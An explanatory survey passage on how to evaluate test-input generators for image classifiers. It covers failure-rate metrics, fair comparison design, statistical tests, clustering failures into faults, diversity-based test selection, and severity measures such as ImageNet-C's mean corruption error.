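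| ImageNet-1K: AdvGAN | 32.0% | 32.0% | 0.30 | 1.28 (0.1) | 60.0 |
| ImageNet-1K: Sinvad | 100% | 100% | 0.94 | infinite (0.0) | 540 |

DeepHunter's results on CIFAR-10 resemble generator A's in the earlier example. It found failures from 72.04 percent of seeds, but only 5.97 percent of the inputs it generated failed. It must have generated at least 12 inputs per seed on average (72.04 ÷ 5.97 ≈ 12). Mzoughi and colleagues suggest that its perturbations are less effective on complex images. But a low input failure rate is also normal for a fuzzing loop, which generates many passing variants and builds on them.

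Sinvad shows the opposite pattern on CIFAR-10, with 80.2 percent of inputs failing but only 52.3 percent of seeds. This can only happen if some seeds produce more inputs than others. For example, if 50 seeds produced eight failing inputs each and another 50 produced two passing inputs each, the input failure rate would be 400 ÷ 500 = 80 percent and the seed failure rate 50 percent. The input failure rate gives more weight to seeds with many inputs, so it can overstate how widespread failures are.

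The ranking changes with the dataset. By the percentage of seeds that failed, AdvGAN came first on MNIST, second on CIFAR-10 and last on ImageNet-1K. DeepFault came last on MNIST and first on CIFAR-10, and it also leads on ImageNet-1K if Sinvad's invalid images are excluded. DeepFault's results had the widest range of the four generators, from 1 to 90 percent, and DeepHunter's had the narrowest, from 34 to 72 percent. However, *Building Robust Deep Learning Models for Visual Perception Tasks* (Mzoughi, 2025), a thesis that includes the same experiment, describes DeepFault's performance as more consistent across tasks.

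Mzoughi and colleagues attribute much of the variation to the complexity of the datasets. But each dataset was paired with a different model, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the dataset from that of the model. The generators also behaved differently across datasets. The average change AdvGAN made to its inputs fell from 5.34 on CIFAR-10 to 1.28 on ImageNet-1K, which may help explain its lower failure rate on ImageNet-1K.

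Averaging over settings may have lowered the scores of DeepHunter and DeepFault. DeepHunter's scores are averages over six coverage criteria, and DeepFault's are averages over three suspicion formulas. In DeepHunter's original experiments, neuron coverage found no failures in one model, while the other criteria found thousands. A tester who knew this would choose a better criterion, but DeepHunter's average still includes neuron coverage.

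### A perfect score from black images

Sinvad's score of 100 percent on ImageNet-1K came from invalid images, because Mzoughi and colleagues could not adapt its autoencoder to the larger photographs. The infinite average change also points to a numerical error, because two images with bounded pixel values cannot be infinitely far apart.

A broken generator can easily get such a score, so a perfect score on ImageNet is a reason to look at the generated images. Suppose the generator returns the same black image for every seed. The model assigns that image to one class, and every seed from another class counts as a failure. If the seeds are spread evenly over the classes, the seed failure rate is 90 percent with ten classes and 99.9 percent with ImageNet's 1,000.

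Mzoughi and colleagues also use the spread in the size of changes to measure diversity. This is a weak measure, because a hundred brightness changes of different strengths would have a large spread despite all being the same kind of change. A blur, a rotation and a dark patch, each 5 units from its seed, would have no spread. Generators that make larger changes also tend to have a larger spread. Mzoughi and colleagues call Sinvad the most diverse generator on CIFAR-10, where its spread is 4.93 compared with DeepHunter's 1.81. But Sinvad's spread is only 17 percent of its average change, while DeepHunter's is 40 percent.

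### Time per image and time per failure

The fastest generator per image may not find failures fastest. DeepFault and AdvGAN make one input per seed, so dividing 3,600 seconds by the time per image and multiplying by the failure rate gives their failures per hour:

| Dataset | DeepFault | AdvGAN |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 202 | 229 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,326 | 120 |
| ImageNet-1K | 2 | 19 |

On MNIST, DeepFault was almost 90 times as fast per image but found slightly fewer failures per hour. On ImageNet-1K, DeepFault made more seeds fail than AdvGAN did, but AdvGAN found failures about nine times as fast.

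These figures are rough because Mzoughi and colleagues timed each generator on only ten seeds. Xiao and colleagues report that a trained AdvGAN makes 1,000 images in under 0.01 seconds, which suggests most of the 15.6 seconds per MNIST image was training time. If the 156 seconds for ten seeds were almost all training, a run on 1,000 seeds would take about 0.16 seconds per image, and AdvGAN would find about 100 times as many failures per hour. DeepFault's times may also include one-time work, such as scoring the units.

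DeepHunter's times are harder to interpret because the study divides total time by "the number of images tested", which could mean seeds or generated images. On CIFAR-10, DeepHunter needed about 13 minutes per failure if the phrase means generated images, or about one minute at most if it means seeds.

### Lessons from software fuzzing

Researchers who test ordinary software have had similar problems. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) examined 32 papers on fuzzers and found flaws in every evaluation. Most did not report how many times the researchers had run each fuzzer. Klees and colleagues also used more than 50,000 hours of processor time on their own experiments, mainly comparing a popular fuzzer, AFL, with a newer version called AFLFast.

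The table shows how many crashing inputs the two found in one program, nm, which lists the names defined in a compiled file. Every row except the first gives medians over many runs.

| Setting | AFL | AFLFast |
|---|---|---|
| One run of each | about 1,200 | about 800 |
| Empty file as seed, 24 hours | 448 | 1,239 |
| One small valid file as seed, 24 hours | 23 | 24 |
| Three sampled files as seeds, 6 hours | 0 | 4 |
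| Three sampled files as seeds, 24 hours | 14 | 8 |

AFLFast usually did far better than AFL when starting from an empty file, but comparing a single, unluckily chosen run of each would have favoured AFL. With a valid file there was no meaningful difference, and with three sampled files the winner depended on when the experiment stopped.

The choice of seed can reverse a conclusion about whether guidance works. When Klees and colleagues ran AFL on the video converter FFmpeg, starting from an empty file, it found a median of 382.5 crashing inputs with coverage guidance and none without. Starting from a valid video, it found 102 with guidance and 5,000 without.

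Klees and colleagues recommend using several kinds of seed, running each test for at least 24 hours, graphing results over time, and applying a statistical test to repeated runs. They used about 30 runs per setting. They also prefer to count distinct bugs rather than crashing inputs. *SoK* (2024), a later study of fuzzing evaluations, repeats their advice and recommends a reasonable baseline and a relevant sample of programs. For neural networks, the sample would consist of models and datasets, and the changing ranks of AdvGAN and DeepFault show why a single model and dataset are not enough.

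### What a fair comparison keeps equal

To compare two generators fairly, a tester should give them the same seeds, budget, access to the model, limits on input changes, and rules for tuning and stopping. The tester should also repeat the experiment often enough to measure chance variation.

The limit on changes matters because larger changes usually cause more failures. Xiao and colleagues let every attack in their comparison change each pixel of an MNIST image by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Generators that redraw the whole image cannot easily share such a limit, but a tester can still compare their failure rates at equal perceptual distance. LATTE found more failures when it moved a digit about halfway to another class instead of about 30 percent of the way, but the average perceptual distance from the seed also rose from 0.11 to about 0.29 on a scale based on an image model's features.

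Test generators cannot always have equal access to the model, because some need gradients. In that case, a tester can compare white-box and black-box generators separately, or report how much the extra access helps.

A test budget can limit the number of model runs or the running time, and the two limits can favour different generators. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, the new generator used about 1 percent of the search budget of another generator, Mimicry, on ImageNet and was also faster. In another setting, Mimicry was faster despite its larger budget because its image models were much smaller. Reporting both the number of runs and the time avoids this problem. Time comparisons also need equal hardware, so *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) assigns one processor core to each fuzzer.

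A new generator can gain an advantage if its developers tune it carefully but run rivals at default settings. In a fair comparison, evaluators tune all generators with equal effort, on models and seeds that are not part of the final test. Comparing generators at their default settings instead shows what a tester gets without any tuning.

A test generator's stopping rule can limit how many failures it finds. A generator that stops at the first failure for each seed can find at most 100 failures from 100 seeds, while one that continues through 20 variants of each seed could find 2,000. Guo and colleagues note that coverage-guided tools typically stop when they reach a coverage target or run out of resources. A tool that stops at its target may use far less of its budget than one that runs to the end.

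### Is the difference due to chance?

Suppose two generators run on the same six batches of 100 seeds. The table shows how many seeds fail in each batch and ranks the differences by size, ignoring their sign:

| Batch | Generator A | Generator B | Difference | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 55 | +7 | 4 |
| 2 | 58 | 54 | +4 | 3 |
| 3 | 71 | 60 | +11 | 6 |
| 4 | 64 | 66 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | 69 | 61 | +8 | 5 |
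| 6 | 60 | 59 | +1 | 1 |

A averages 64.0 and B 59.2. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately, which gives 19 and 2. If neither generator were better, all 2⁶ = 64 combinations of signs would be equally likely. The smaller total is 2 or less in six of them, so the probability of a result at least this lopsided by chance, the p-value, is 6 ÷ 64 = 0.094. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the difference is not statistically significant.

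The Vargha-Delaney effect size, written Â₁₂, measures how often one generator beats the other. It compares every result from A with every result from B and counts a tie as half a win:

Â₁₂ = (wins for A + ½ × ties) ÷ all pairs

Of the 36 pairs here, A scores higher in 27 and ties in one, which counts as half, so Â₁₂ is 27.5 ÷ 36 = 0.76. A value of 0.5 means that neither tends to score higher, and by convention 0.71 or more is a large effect. A's advantage looks large, but six batches each are too few to rule out chance.

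More repeats would help, because with five paired batches this test gives a p-value of 2 ÷ 32 = 0.0625 even if one generator wins every time, which is above the usual threshold. If the runs are independent, researchers can use the related Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the results together. Klees and colleagues used it to compare AFL and AFLFast on the image converter gif2png. The medians were 39 and 51 crashing inputs, but the difference was not significant even with 30 runs each.

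Mzoughi and colleagues compared the generators using a Wilcoxon test and the Â₁₂ effect size, and found significant differences. They also report a "large effect size (Â₁₂ > 0.5) in most cases", but a value just above 0.5 would be negligible. These statistics also cannot correct an unfair design. If one generator makes much larger changes to the inputs than another, more repeats will only make the resulting difference more certain.

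### Controls in recent comparisons

Two comparisons from 2026 control the number of tests more strictly than Mzoughi and colleagues did. One is the evaluation of LATTE. The other is in *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (Duan, Che and Yang, 2026), which introduces the white-box generator BayesWarp. BayesWarp finds the parts of an image that most affect the model's answer, changes only those, and uses a statistical model of earlier results to choose the next change.

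| Control | Mzoughi and colleagues | LATTE | BayesWarp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same seeds | Yes, 1,000 per dataset | Yes, 100 | Yes, 100 |
| Same limit on changes | No | No, but measures distance from seeds | No, but measures similarity to seeds |
| Same model access | Mixed | All black-box | All white-box |
| Same number of tests | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rivals' settings | Defaults | Original settings | Original settings in some cases |
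| Repeats | 10 different batches | 10 runs | 5 runs |
| Treatment of chance | Statistical tests | Standard deviations | Averages only |

In the comparison with Sinvad and Mimicry described in the entries for LATTE, LATTE had some advantage in tuning because its developers chose how far to move the seeds after seeing results on the same datasets. Sinvad made 29 percent of seeds fail for LeNet-5 on MNIST in this comparison, but 89 percent in the study by Mzoughi and colleagues. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the figures were 43 percent and 52.3 percent. Both studies used the same generator, model types and datasets, so differences in settings or training must matter a great deal. Scores from separate papers therefore cannot safely be combined in one ranking.

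The LATTE paper is also unclear about its test budget. It reports 2,982 failures in LeNet-4, a digit classifier, but describes the budget both as 10,000 tests for each of 100 seeds and as 10,000 tests in total. The input failure rate is 0.3 percent under the first description and 30 percent under the second.

Duan and colleagues ran each rival tool on only two of their three datasets, because some tools depend on rules designed for particular models. They distinguish fully controlled comparisons from "reference comparisons", in which a rival runs on the models and datasets from its original paper. Making this distinction is more honest than presenting all the results as equally fair.

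They also replaced BayesWarp's guided choices with random ones and kept the number of tests the same. The random version found 5.0 percent as many failures as the guided version on all six models, from 159.5 against 3,190.4 on LeNet-4 to 280.2 against 5,604.2 on ResNet50. Separate measurements on such different models would hardly ever agree so closely, so this result needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

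## From many failures to distinct faults

Even when two generators have the same seeds, budgets and limits, comparing their failure counts may not show how many different weaknesses each one found. Suppose the training data for a digit classifier contained almost no 7s with a crossbar, and the classifier reads such 7s as 2s. A generator that keeps shifting, tilting and blurring a crossed 7 could report a thousand failures, all of which a developer might fix by adding crossed 7s to the training data.

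A programmer can prove that many failures share a cause by correcting one line of code and rerunning the tests. This doesn't work for a neural network, because its behavior isn't set by separate lines of code. A digit classifier's answer for a handwritten 7 with a crossbar depends on thousands of weights that it also uses for every other digit, and usually nobody can tell which of them are wrong. Testers therefore group failures by what they have in common and treat each group as a fault.

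### Grouping failures by clustering

Several later studies use a method from *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, in which Aghababaeyan and colleagues estimate the number of faults in an image classifier:

1. Run the classifier on its training and test images, and collect every image it gets wrong.
2. Run each of these images through VGG-16, a separate network trained on ImageNet photographs, and record 512 of its internal outputs. These numbers, called features, describe things like shapes and colours.
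3. Add two more numbers, one for the image's true class and one for the class the tested model predicted. They help separate images that look alike but fail differently, such as 4s read as 9s and 9s read as 4s.
4. Reduce the 514 numbers to far fewer with UMAP, a program that tries to keep similar images close together. Clustering works poorly with hundreds of dimensions because the images are spread too thinly.
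5. Find the dense groups with HDBSCAN, a clustering program that accepts groups of any shape and labels isolated images as noise.
6. Discard the noise and count each remaining cluster as one fault.

UMAP and HDBSCAN both have settings that affect the result, such as the smallest group that can count as a cluster. The researchers tried more than 500 combinations for each model. They chose among them mainly with two scores, one of which is the Silhouette score. For a single image, it is:

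silhouette = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

Here a is the image's average distance to the rest of its own cluster, and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. If a is 2 and b is 6, the score is (6 − 2) ÷ 6 = 0.67. The other score, DBCV, makes a similar comparison using density. Both scores are higher for compact, well-separated clusters, but the failures in such a cluster need not share a cause. The researchers also looked at heatmaps of the features and found that most clusters had a consistent pattern.

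The table shows the resulting estimates. All the images are ordinary ones, without perturbations.

| Model and dataset | Failures in training and test data | Estimated faults | Test failures discarded as noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 9,270 | 85 | 58 of 1,215 |
| LeNet-1, MNIST | 11,296 | 137 | 72 of 1,542 |
| LeNet-4, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 6,793 | 141 | 101 of 1,157 |
| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 2,880 | 187 | 56 of 1,707 |
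| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 3,575 | 177 | 78 of 1,384 |
| LeNet-5, SVHN | 3,160 | 147 | 213 of 3,009 |

LeNet-5 on MNIST had over three times as many failures as the 12-layer network but fewer than half as many estimated faults. That is roughly 109 failures per fault for LeNet-5 and 15 for the 12-layer network.

A simpler approach is to count each pair of true and predicted classes as one type of fault, as Gao and colleagues did in a selection method called ATS. Aghababaeyan and colleagues found 85 clusters for LeNet-5 on MNIST, fewer than the 90 such pairs that ten digits allow, though they describe their clustering as more fine-grained.

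### Testing the clusters by retraining

If the model fails on all the images in a cluster for the same reason, retraining it on some of them should also fix the rest. The researchers added a random 85 percent of one cluster to the original training data, retrained the model, and tested it on the other 15 percent. They did this five times per cluster and averaged the results. They also tested each retrained model on all the other clusters. The original model's accuracy on every cluster was zero, because the clusters contain only its errors.

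| Network (both on CIFAR-10) | Accuracy on the rest of the same cluster | Accuracy on other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network | 66.64% | 27.74% |
| ResNet20 | 69% | 29.80% |

The first figure seems to be slightly wrong, since the ten results it is based on average 64.64 percent. The error hardly affects the conclusion, because across both networks the lowest accuracy on the rest of a cluster was 55 percent and the highest average on other clusters was 31 percent.

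A fix for one cluster mostly helped that cluster, which is good evidence that the clusters are more than arbitrary groups. It is weaker evidence that each cluster has a single cause, because training on correctly labelled images tends to help with similar images whatever caused the errors. A useful control would be to retrain on the same number of failures, with the same true and predicted classes, but chosen without regard to the clusters. If that worked as well, the image features would be adding little.

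The experiment provides even less evidence on whether the number of clusters is right. Suppose the method had split one fault of the 12-layer network into two clusters. Retraining on one cluster should then also fix about 67 percent of the other cluster, instead of 28 percent. But the study averages over all 186 other clusters, so this would raise the average by only about 0.2 percentage points, too little to notice. Reporting the accuracy for each pair of clusters would reveal such splits.

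The researchers ran this check on only the ten largest clusters of each network, out of 187 and 177, because most clusters were too small. A cluster of 15 images would leave only two for testing. They did not run the check on LeNet-5, so the estimate of 85 faults depends on the method working as well on handwritten digits as it did on the largest clusters of small photographs.

The researchers suggest that accuracy reached nearly 30 percent on other clusters because fixing one fault partly fixes related ones. But retraining involves randomness, so a model retrained on the original data alone would probably also get some of its old errors right. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much the faults overlap.

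### When fewer failures reveal more faults

To compare two generators by the faults they uncover, a tester can pool their failures, cluster them once, and count how many clusters contain failures from each generator. Clustering each generator's failures separately would be less reliable, because the clustering settings could differ and the same fault might look different in each set.

Suppose generator A finds 1,000 failures in a digit classifier and generator B finds 200:

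| Cluster | Failures from A | Failures from B |
|---|---|---|
| Thin 5s read as 6s | 620 | 40 |
| Bold 5s read as 3s | 330 | 35 |
| Open 9s read as 4s | 0 | 45 |
| Crossed 7s read as 2s | 0 | 30 |
| Slanted 1s read as 7s | 0 | 25 |
| Noise | 50 | 25 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 |

A found five times as many failures as B but only two faults, compared with B's five. That is 500 failures per fault for A and 40 for B. A developer who retrained the classifier on A's failures would miss its problems with 9s, 7s and 1s.

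The result still depends on the clustering. If a cluster had to contain at least 50 images, the last three groups would become noise and the generators would tie at two faults each. Discarding the noise also affects the count. If each noise image came from its own fault, A would lead by 52 faults to 30. That extreme case is unlikely, but a tester should report how many failures the method discarded and repeat the count with several settings.

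Spurious failures need to be removed before clustering, because clustering will not expose them. If a generator turns 5s into real 6s, the images look alike and are all recorded as 5s and predicted as 6s, so they can form a neat cluster and count as a fault.

Perturbations could also make one weakness appear as two clusters, because VGG-16 may produce different features for a blurred photograph and a foggy one. A generator that uses many kinds of perturbation would then seem to find more faults than it did. The original study clustered only unperturbed images, so it provides no evidence on how often this happens.

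### Geometric diversity

A tester cannot count faults before knowing which answers are wrong, and labelling images takes time. Aghababaeyan and colleagues therefore looked for a quantity that could predict how many faults a set of images would reveal without labels or access to the model. Their best candidate was geometric diversity:

geometric diversity = determinant of (V × Vᵀ)

V is a table with one row per image and one column per VGG-16 feature, with each feature scaled from 0 to 1. Vᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. For two images with two features each, the formula gives the squared area of the parallelogram formed by their two rows. Images with features (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) span an area of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.80, so their diversity is 0.80² = 0.64. If the second image is instead (0.8, 0.2), the area is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.10 and the diversity is 0.10²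 = 0.01.

With more images, the area becomes a volume in many dimensions. A duplicate image makes this volume zero, so the tester has to remove duplicates first. The volume is also zero if a set contains more images than features, and the tester then needs a layer of VGG-16 with more outputs. The researchers used the logarithm of the determinant because the determinant itself can become too large for a computer to store.

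To test the measure, the researchers drew 60 random sets of images at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, for each of the six models. For each of the 30 combinations of model and set size, they checked whether sets with higher scores also revealed more of the estimated faults.

| Measure | Combinations with a significant positive correlation |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 of 30 |
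| Standard deviation of the features | 10 of 30 |
| k-multisection neuron coverage | 5 of 30 |
| Top-k neuron coverage (units that were among the most active in their layer) | 4 of 30 |
| Surprise coverage, likelihood-based | 3 of 30 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 of 30 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 2 of 30 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage (units pushed above their training range) | 2 of 30 |
| Surprise coverage, distance-based | 0 of 30 |

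Geometric diversity was far more consistent than the coverage criteria, but its correlations with fault counts were modest. They ranged from 0.26 to 0.39 for the two MNIST models, and even the highest accounts for only about 15 percent of the variation in rank. The researchers expected modest correlations because the fault counts are approximate.

Geometric diversity also has an advantage in this comparison, because it measures how widely images are spread in VGG-16's features, and the fault clusters are groups in those same features. A widely spread set will tend to reach more clusters even if the clusters are unrelated to the causes of the failures. Coverage criteria use the tested model's own units, so they lack this advantage.

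The researchers addressed part of this concern. They clustered all the test images for two models, including the correctly classified ones, and counted how many of these clusters each random set reached. That number had no significant positive correlation with the number of faults, so a set that reaches more groups of images does not necessarily reach more groups of failures. A more direct check would be to repeat the experiment with one network's features for diversity and another's for clustering.

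### Choosing images that reveal different faults

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *DeepGD*, used geometric diversity to choose which images people should label. DeepGD selects existing images and does not generate any, but it faces the same problem of repeated failures. The paper illustrates this with two sets of ten images. The model fails on 70 percent of the first set and 40 percent of the second, but the second set's four failures come from four different faults, which are all the faults there are. Its score is therefore perfect:

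fault detection rate = faults revealed ÷ the smaller of (number of images selected, total faults)

For the second set, the rate is 4 ÷ 4 = 100 percent. If three images reveal only one of the four faults, the rate is 1 ÷ 3 = 33 percent, because three images can reveal at most three faults.

DeepGD runs NSGA-II, the evolutionary algorithm that balances several objectives, on whole sets of images. One objective is geometric diversity. The other is the average Gini score, which is high when the model is unsure:

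Gini score = 1 − sum of the squared confidences

A model with confidences of 0.9 and 0.1 in two classes scores 0.18, and one with 0.5 in each scores 0.50. Uncertainty makes failures more likely, and diversity is meant to stop the search from repeatedly choosing the same failure.

With 100 MNIST images, DeepGD revealed 40 percent of LeNet-5's 85 estimated faults (about 34), compared with 13 percent (about 11) for random selection. DeepGD was the best or joint best method for all six models and all three set sizes, but it led the next best method by at most 4 percentage points.

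Most of DeepGD's gain over random selection came from using uncertainty. Averaged over the six models, sets of 100 random images had a fault detection rate of about 12 percent, compared with 42 percent for DeepGini, which uses the Gini score alone, and 47 percent for DeepGD. The extra 5 points may slightly overstate the benefit of diversity, because DeepGD maximises diversity in the same features that define the faults.

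A retraining experiment avoids this circularity. Aghababaeyan and colleagues retrained each model with 300 selected images added to its training data, then measured its accuracy on rotated, sheared, zoomed, blurred, and brighter or darker versions of the test images. On average, DeepGD's selections achieved 38 percent of the improvement gained by retraining on all of these altered images, compared with 30 to 32 percent for the three strongest rivals. DeepGD's selections therefore seem useful even if the fault counts are wrong.

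### Predicting how many faults a test set will reveal

*TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) uses the clusters to judge whether a test set is good enough before anyone labels it. The method clusters the model's failures on its training data, which is already labelled. It then draws many sets of training images, calculates each set's fault detection rate, and fits a curve that predicts this rate from a score that needs no labels.

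A mutation score worked best. It measures how well a test set distinguishes the original model from many slightly damaged copies, made, for example, by shuffling some of the weights. Predictions based on this score had a typical error of 9 percentage points on new test sets, compared with 17 points for distance-based surprise coverage.

Surprise coverage had a correlation of about 0.99 with the fault detection rate on the training data, although the distance-based version had no significant correlation in any of the 30 combinations in the earlier study. The main reason is probably that TEASMA deliberately uses test sets of many sizes, and larger sets both cover more and reveal more faults. The correlation is fine for judging whether a test set is large enough, but it does not show that surprise coverage can be used to pick the better of two equally large sets.

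TEASMA also shows why fault counts are comparable only within a single clustering. Its LeNet-5 for MNIST was 96 percent accurate and had 307 estimated faults, while the earlier LeNet-5 was 87.85 percent accurate and had 85. At 96 percent accuracy, the better model made about 2,400 errors on the training data, or roughly 8 per fault, compared with 109 per fault for the weaker one. Most of this difference seems likely to come from the two studies clustering different failures and choosing their settings separately, though the better model could also have more small weaknesses.

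### Adding concepts that people can name

A cluster has no name, so a developer still has to work out what its images have in common. CAFD, which Abbasishahkoo and colleagues introduced in 2026, brings in descriptions that people can understand. It uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to find the ten concepts that best fit each image. It then calculates how often the tested model fails on training images with each concept:

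concept failure ratio = misclassified training images with the concept ÷ all training images with the concept

If the model misclassifies 40 of 200 training images that contain snow, the ratio for snow is 0.20. CAFD combines these ratios with the model's confidence and the labels of similar training images to predict which new images the model will misclassify.

CAFD's evaluation still counts faults with the original clustering method, without using the concepts. The researchers estimated 319 faults for a CIFAR-10 model, 690 for a CIFAR-100 model and 5,801 for an ImageNet model, and they acknowledge that these numbers are approximate.

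When each method could select 1 percent of the test images, CAFD's fault detection rates were 75, 78 and 81 percent on the three datasets, compared with 68, 68 and 76 percent for the best rival. The paper describes these leads of 5 to 10 percentage points as improvements of 21 to 31 percent because it divides each lead by the gap between the rival's score and a perfect score. It does not compare CAFD with DeepGD, which is too slow for datasets as large as ImageNet.

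CAFD's results also show that the fault detection rate can fall even when more faults are found. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of selected images from 100 to 300 raised the number of faults found from 75 to about 171, but lowered the rate from 75 to 57 percent. The rate fell because it is the number of faults found divided by the most that the selected images could have revealed, which tripled from 100 to 300.

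### Checking the count against known faults

DeepGD, TEASMA and CAFD all use the same clustering, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the clustering counts faults correctly. Aghababaeyan and colleagues acknowledge in the original study that there is "no direct way" to check the accuracy of their estimates.

Planted faults, like those Dunn and colleagues trained into their networks, could be used to partly check the clustering. A researcher could plant five such faults in one network, collect its failures, and see whether the failures from each fault form their own cluster. If the clustering split one fault into three clusters or merged two into one, the settings were wrong.

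TEASMA considered a related tool, DeepCrime, which alters the training data or training program in ways based on real developers' mistakes, but did not use it because it has to train many networks. In a trial with LeNet-5 on MNIST, DeepCrime took over 123 hours, compared with less than 49 minutes for the tool that damages an already trained model. Checking the clustering on a few networks with planted faults should take much less time than DeepCrime did. However, planted faults are probably more distinct than natural ones, so a method that separates planted faults correctly could still miscount natural ones.

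## Measuring how severe a failure is

A count of faults gives a missed stop sign the same weight as a misread parking sign. Many studies therefore also report how severe the failures are, but they use "severity" for at least four different quantities:

- The perturbation level is how strongly the tester changed the input.
- The accuracy lost is how far the model's accuracy on a whole test set falls under that change.
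- The smallest failing change is the least alteration of an input that makes the model fail, so a smaller value is worse.
- The consequence is what the error would cause, such as a collision.

Suppose a tester finds four failures in a classifier that reads traffic signs for a self-driving car:

| Failure | Level | Accuracy lost in that setting | Smallest failing change (L2) | Likely consequence |
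|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow: 50 limit read as 40 | 5 | 20 points | 9 | Car drives a little too slowly |
| Blur: 80 limit read as 70 | 4 | 45 points | 6 | Car drives a little too slowly |
| Noise: parking sign read as hospital sign | 2 | 10 points | 1 | None |
| Brightness: stop sign read as priority sign | 1 | 3 points | 4 | Car enters a junction without stopping |

Each failure is the worst of the four on a different measure. The snow failure has the highest level, the blur failure lowers accuracy the most, the noise failure needs the smallest change, and only the brightness failure is likely to hurt anyone.

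The perturbation level is the weakest measure because the tester chooses it. A high level can also make a failure look worse than it is, since a failure at level 5 is easier to excuse than one at level 1. The smallest change that causes a failure avoids this problem, and some adversarial attacks search for it, but it does not measure what happens after the error. Accuracy loss is measured across a whole setting, so it cannot rank individual failures within it. Consequences matter most in practice, but a tester can measure them only for a system that acts, such as a car or a drone.

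### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

Levels are still useful for comparing models if every model is tested at the same ones, as in ImageNet-C. Its 15 corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as pixelation. Hendrycks and Dietterich advise against training a network on these corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how well it handles unfamiliar ones.

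Some corruptions are much harder than others, so an average of raw error rates would mostly reflect the hard ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

corruption error = sum of the network's error rates at the five levels ÷ sum of AlexNet's error rates at the five levels

For example, the error rates in fog might be:

| Fog level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
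|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 60% | 65% | 75% | 80% | 90% | 370 |
| Tested network | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 75% | 255 |

The corruption error for fog is 255 ÷ 370 = 0.69, or 69 percent. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of this figure over all 15 corruptions. These are the published values for ResNet-50, a widely used classifier:

| Group | Corruption errors (%) | Sum |
|---|---|---|
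| Noise | 80, 82, 83 | 245 |
| Blur | 75, 89, 78, 80 | 322 |
| Weather | 78, 75, 66, 57 | 276 |
| Digital | 71, 85, 77, 77 | 310 |

The total is 1,153, and dividing it by 15 gives 76.9. The official mCE is 76.7, and the difference comes from rounding in the published values.

ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 means that its error rate on corrupted images was, on average, about 77 percent of AlexNet's, not that it misclassified 76.7 percent of the images. On uncorrupted images, ResNet-50's error rate was 23.9 percent and AlexNet's was 43.5 percent, a ratio of 55 percent. ResNet-50's relative lead over AlexNet is therefore smaller on corrupted images.

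The mCE also includes errors that a network makes without any corruption. To isolate the damage done by the corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract the error rate on clean images at each level, for both networks. If the clean error rates in the fog example are 24 percent for the tested network and 44 percent for AlexNet, the relative corruption error is:

(255 − 5 × 24) ÷ (370 − 5 × 44) = 135 ÷ 150 = 0.90

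The tested network makes far fewer errors than AlexNet in fog, but fog raises its error rate almost as much as it raises AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich found the same pattern in real networks. From AlexNet to ResNet, the mean corruption error (mCE) fell considerably, while the relative mCE, which measures how much corruption raises the error rate, hardly improved. Most of the progress came from better classification in general, not from better resistance to corruption.

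Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline would do in place of AlexNet, but the choice can change a ranking. Suppose there are only two corruptions, and AlexNet's average error rates are 60 and 90 percent:

| | Error, corruption 1 | Error, corruption 2 | Plain average | Average after dividing by AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network X | 30% | 80% | 55.0% | 69.4% |
| Network Y | 42% | 66% | 54.0% | 71.7% |

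Y has the lower plain average error, but X has the better mCE. The mCE divides a model's error on each corruption by AlexNet's error, which gives more weight to the corruption that AlexNet handles better. It then averages the 15 resulting ratios equally, regardless of how often each corruption would occur in real camera images.

A companion test set, ImageNet-P, measures stability instead. Each test is a short sequence of frames in which an image changes slightly, and the score is the share of steps at which the network's answer changes. Three changes in 30 steps give a score of 10 percent. A network that calls a cat a dog in every frame scores a perfect 0, so the score is a poor guide to how many answers are wrong.

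### Predicting the damage from combined perturbations

ImageNet-C applies one corruption at a time. For several at once, Arif and colleagues use their tool TestifAI to predict most of the results.

If perturbations act independently, a model that scores 0.9 under a contrast change, 0.8 under scaling and 0.7 under blur should score 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 under all three. If they don't, the score is 0.7 when the images that fail under contrast and scaling also fail under blur and the combination causes no other failures. The score is at most 0.4 when each perturbation causes failures on different images, and it is lower still if some images that pass under each perturbation alone fail under all three.

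Multiplying the scores also gives misleading results for models that make many errors to begin with. The object detector in the study, YOLOv11, scored 0.822 on unchanged driving scenes. Three perturbations with no effect would each leave that score the same, but the product of the three scores would be 0.56. Dividing each score by the original score before multiplying would fix this.

Arif and colleagues suggest measuring pairs of perturbations first. With three perturbations, the 216 settings divide as follows:

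| Perturbations active | Settings | What TestifAI does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Runs them |
| One | 15 | Runs them |
| Two | 75 | Runs them |
| Three | 125 | Predicts them |

If the results for pairs match the products of the single scores, a tester can multiply single scores to predict the results for the remaining 125 settings. If they don't match, TestifAI learns the pattern with a random forest, a collection of 100 decision trees. It trains the forest on the levels in each setting and whether the model classified each image correctly. A tree splits these examples with questions such as "is blur above 2?" until each group contains similar settings. Its prediction for a new setting is the share of correct answers in the group that setting falls into.

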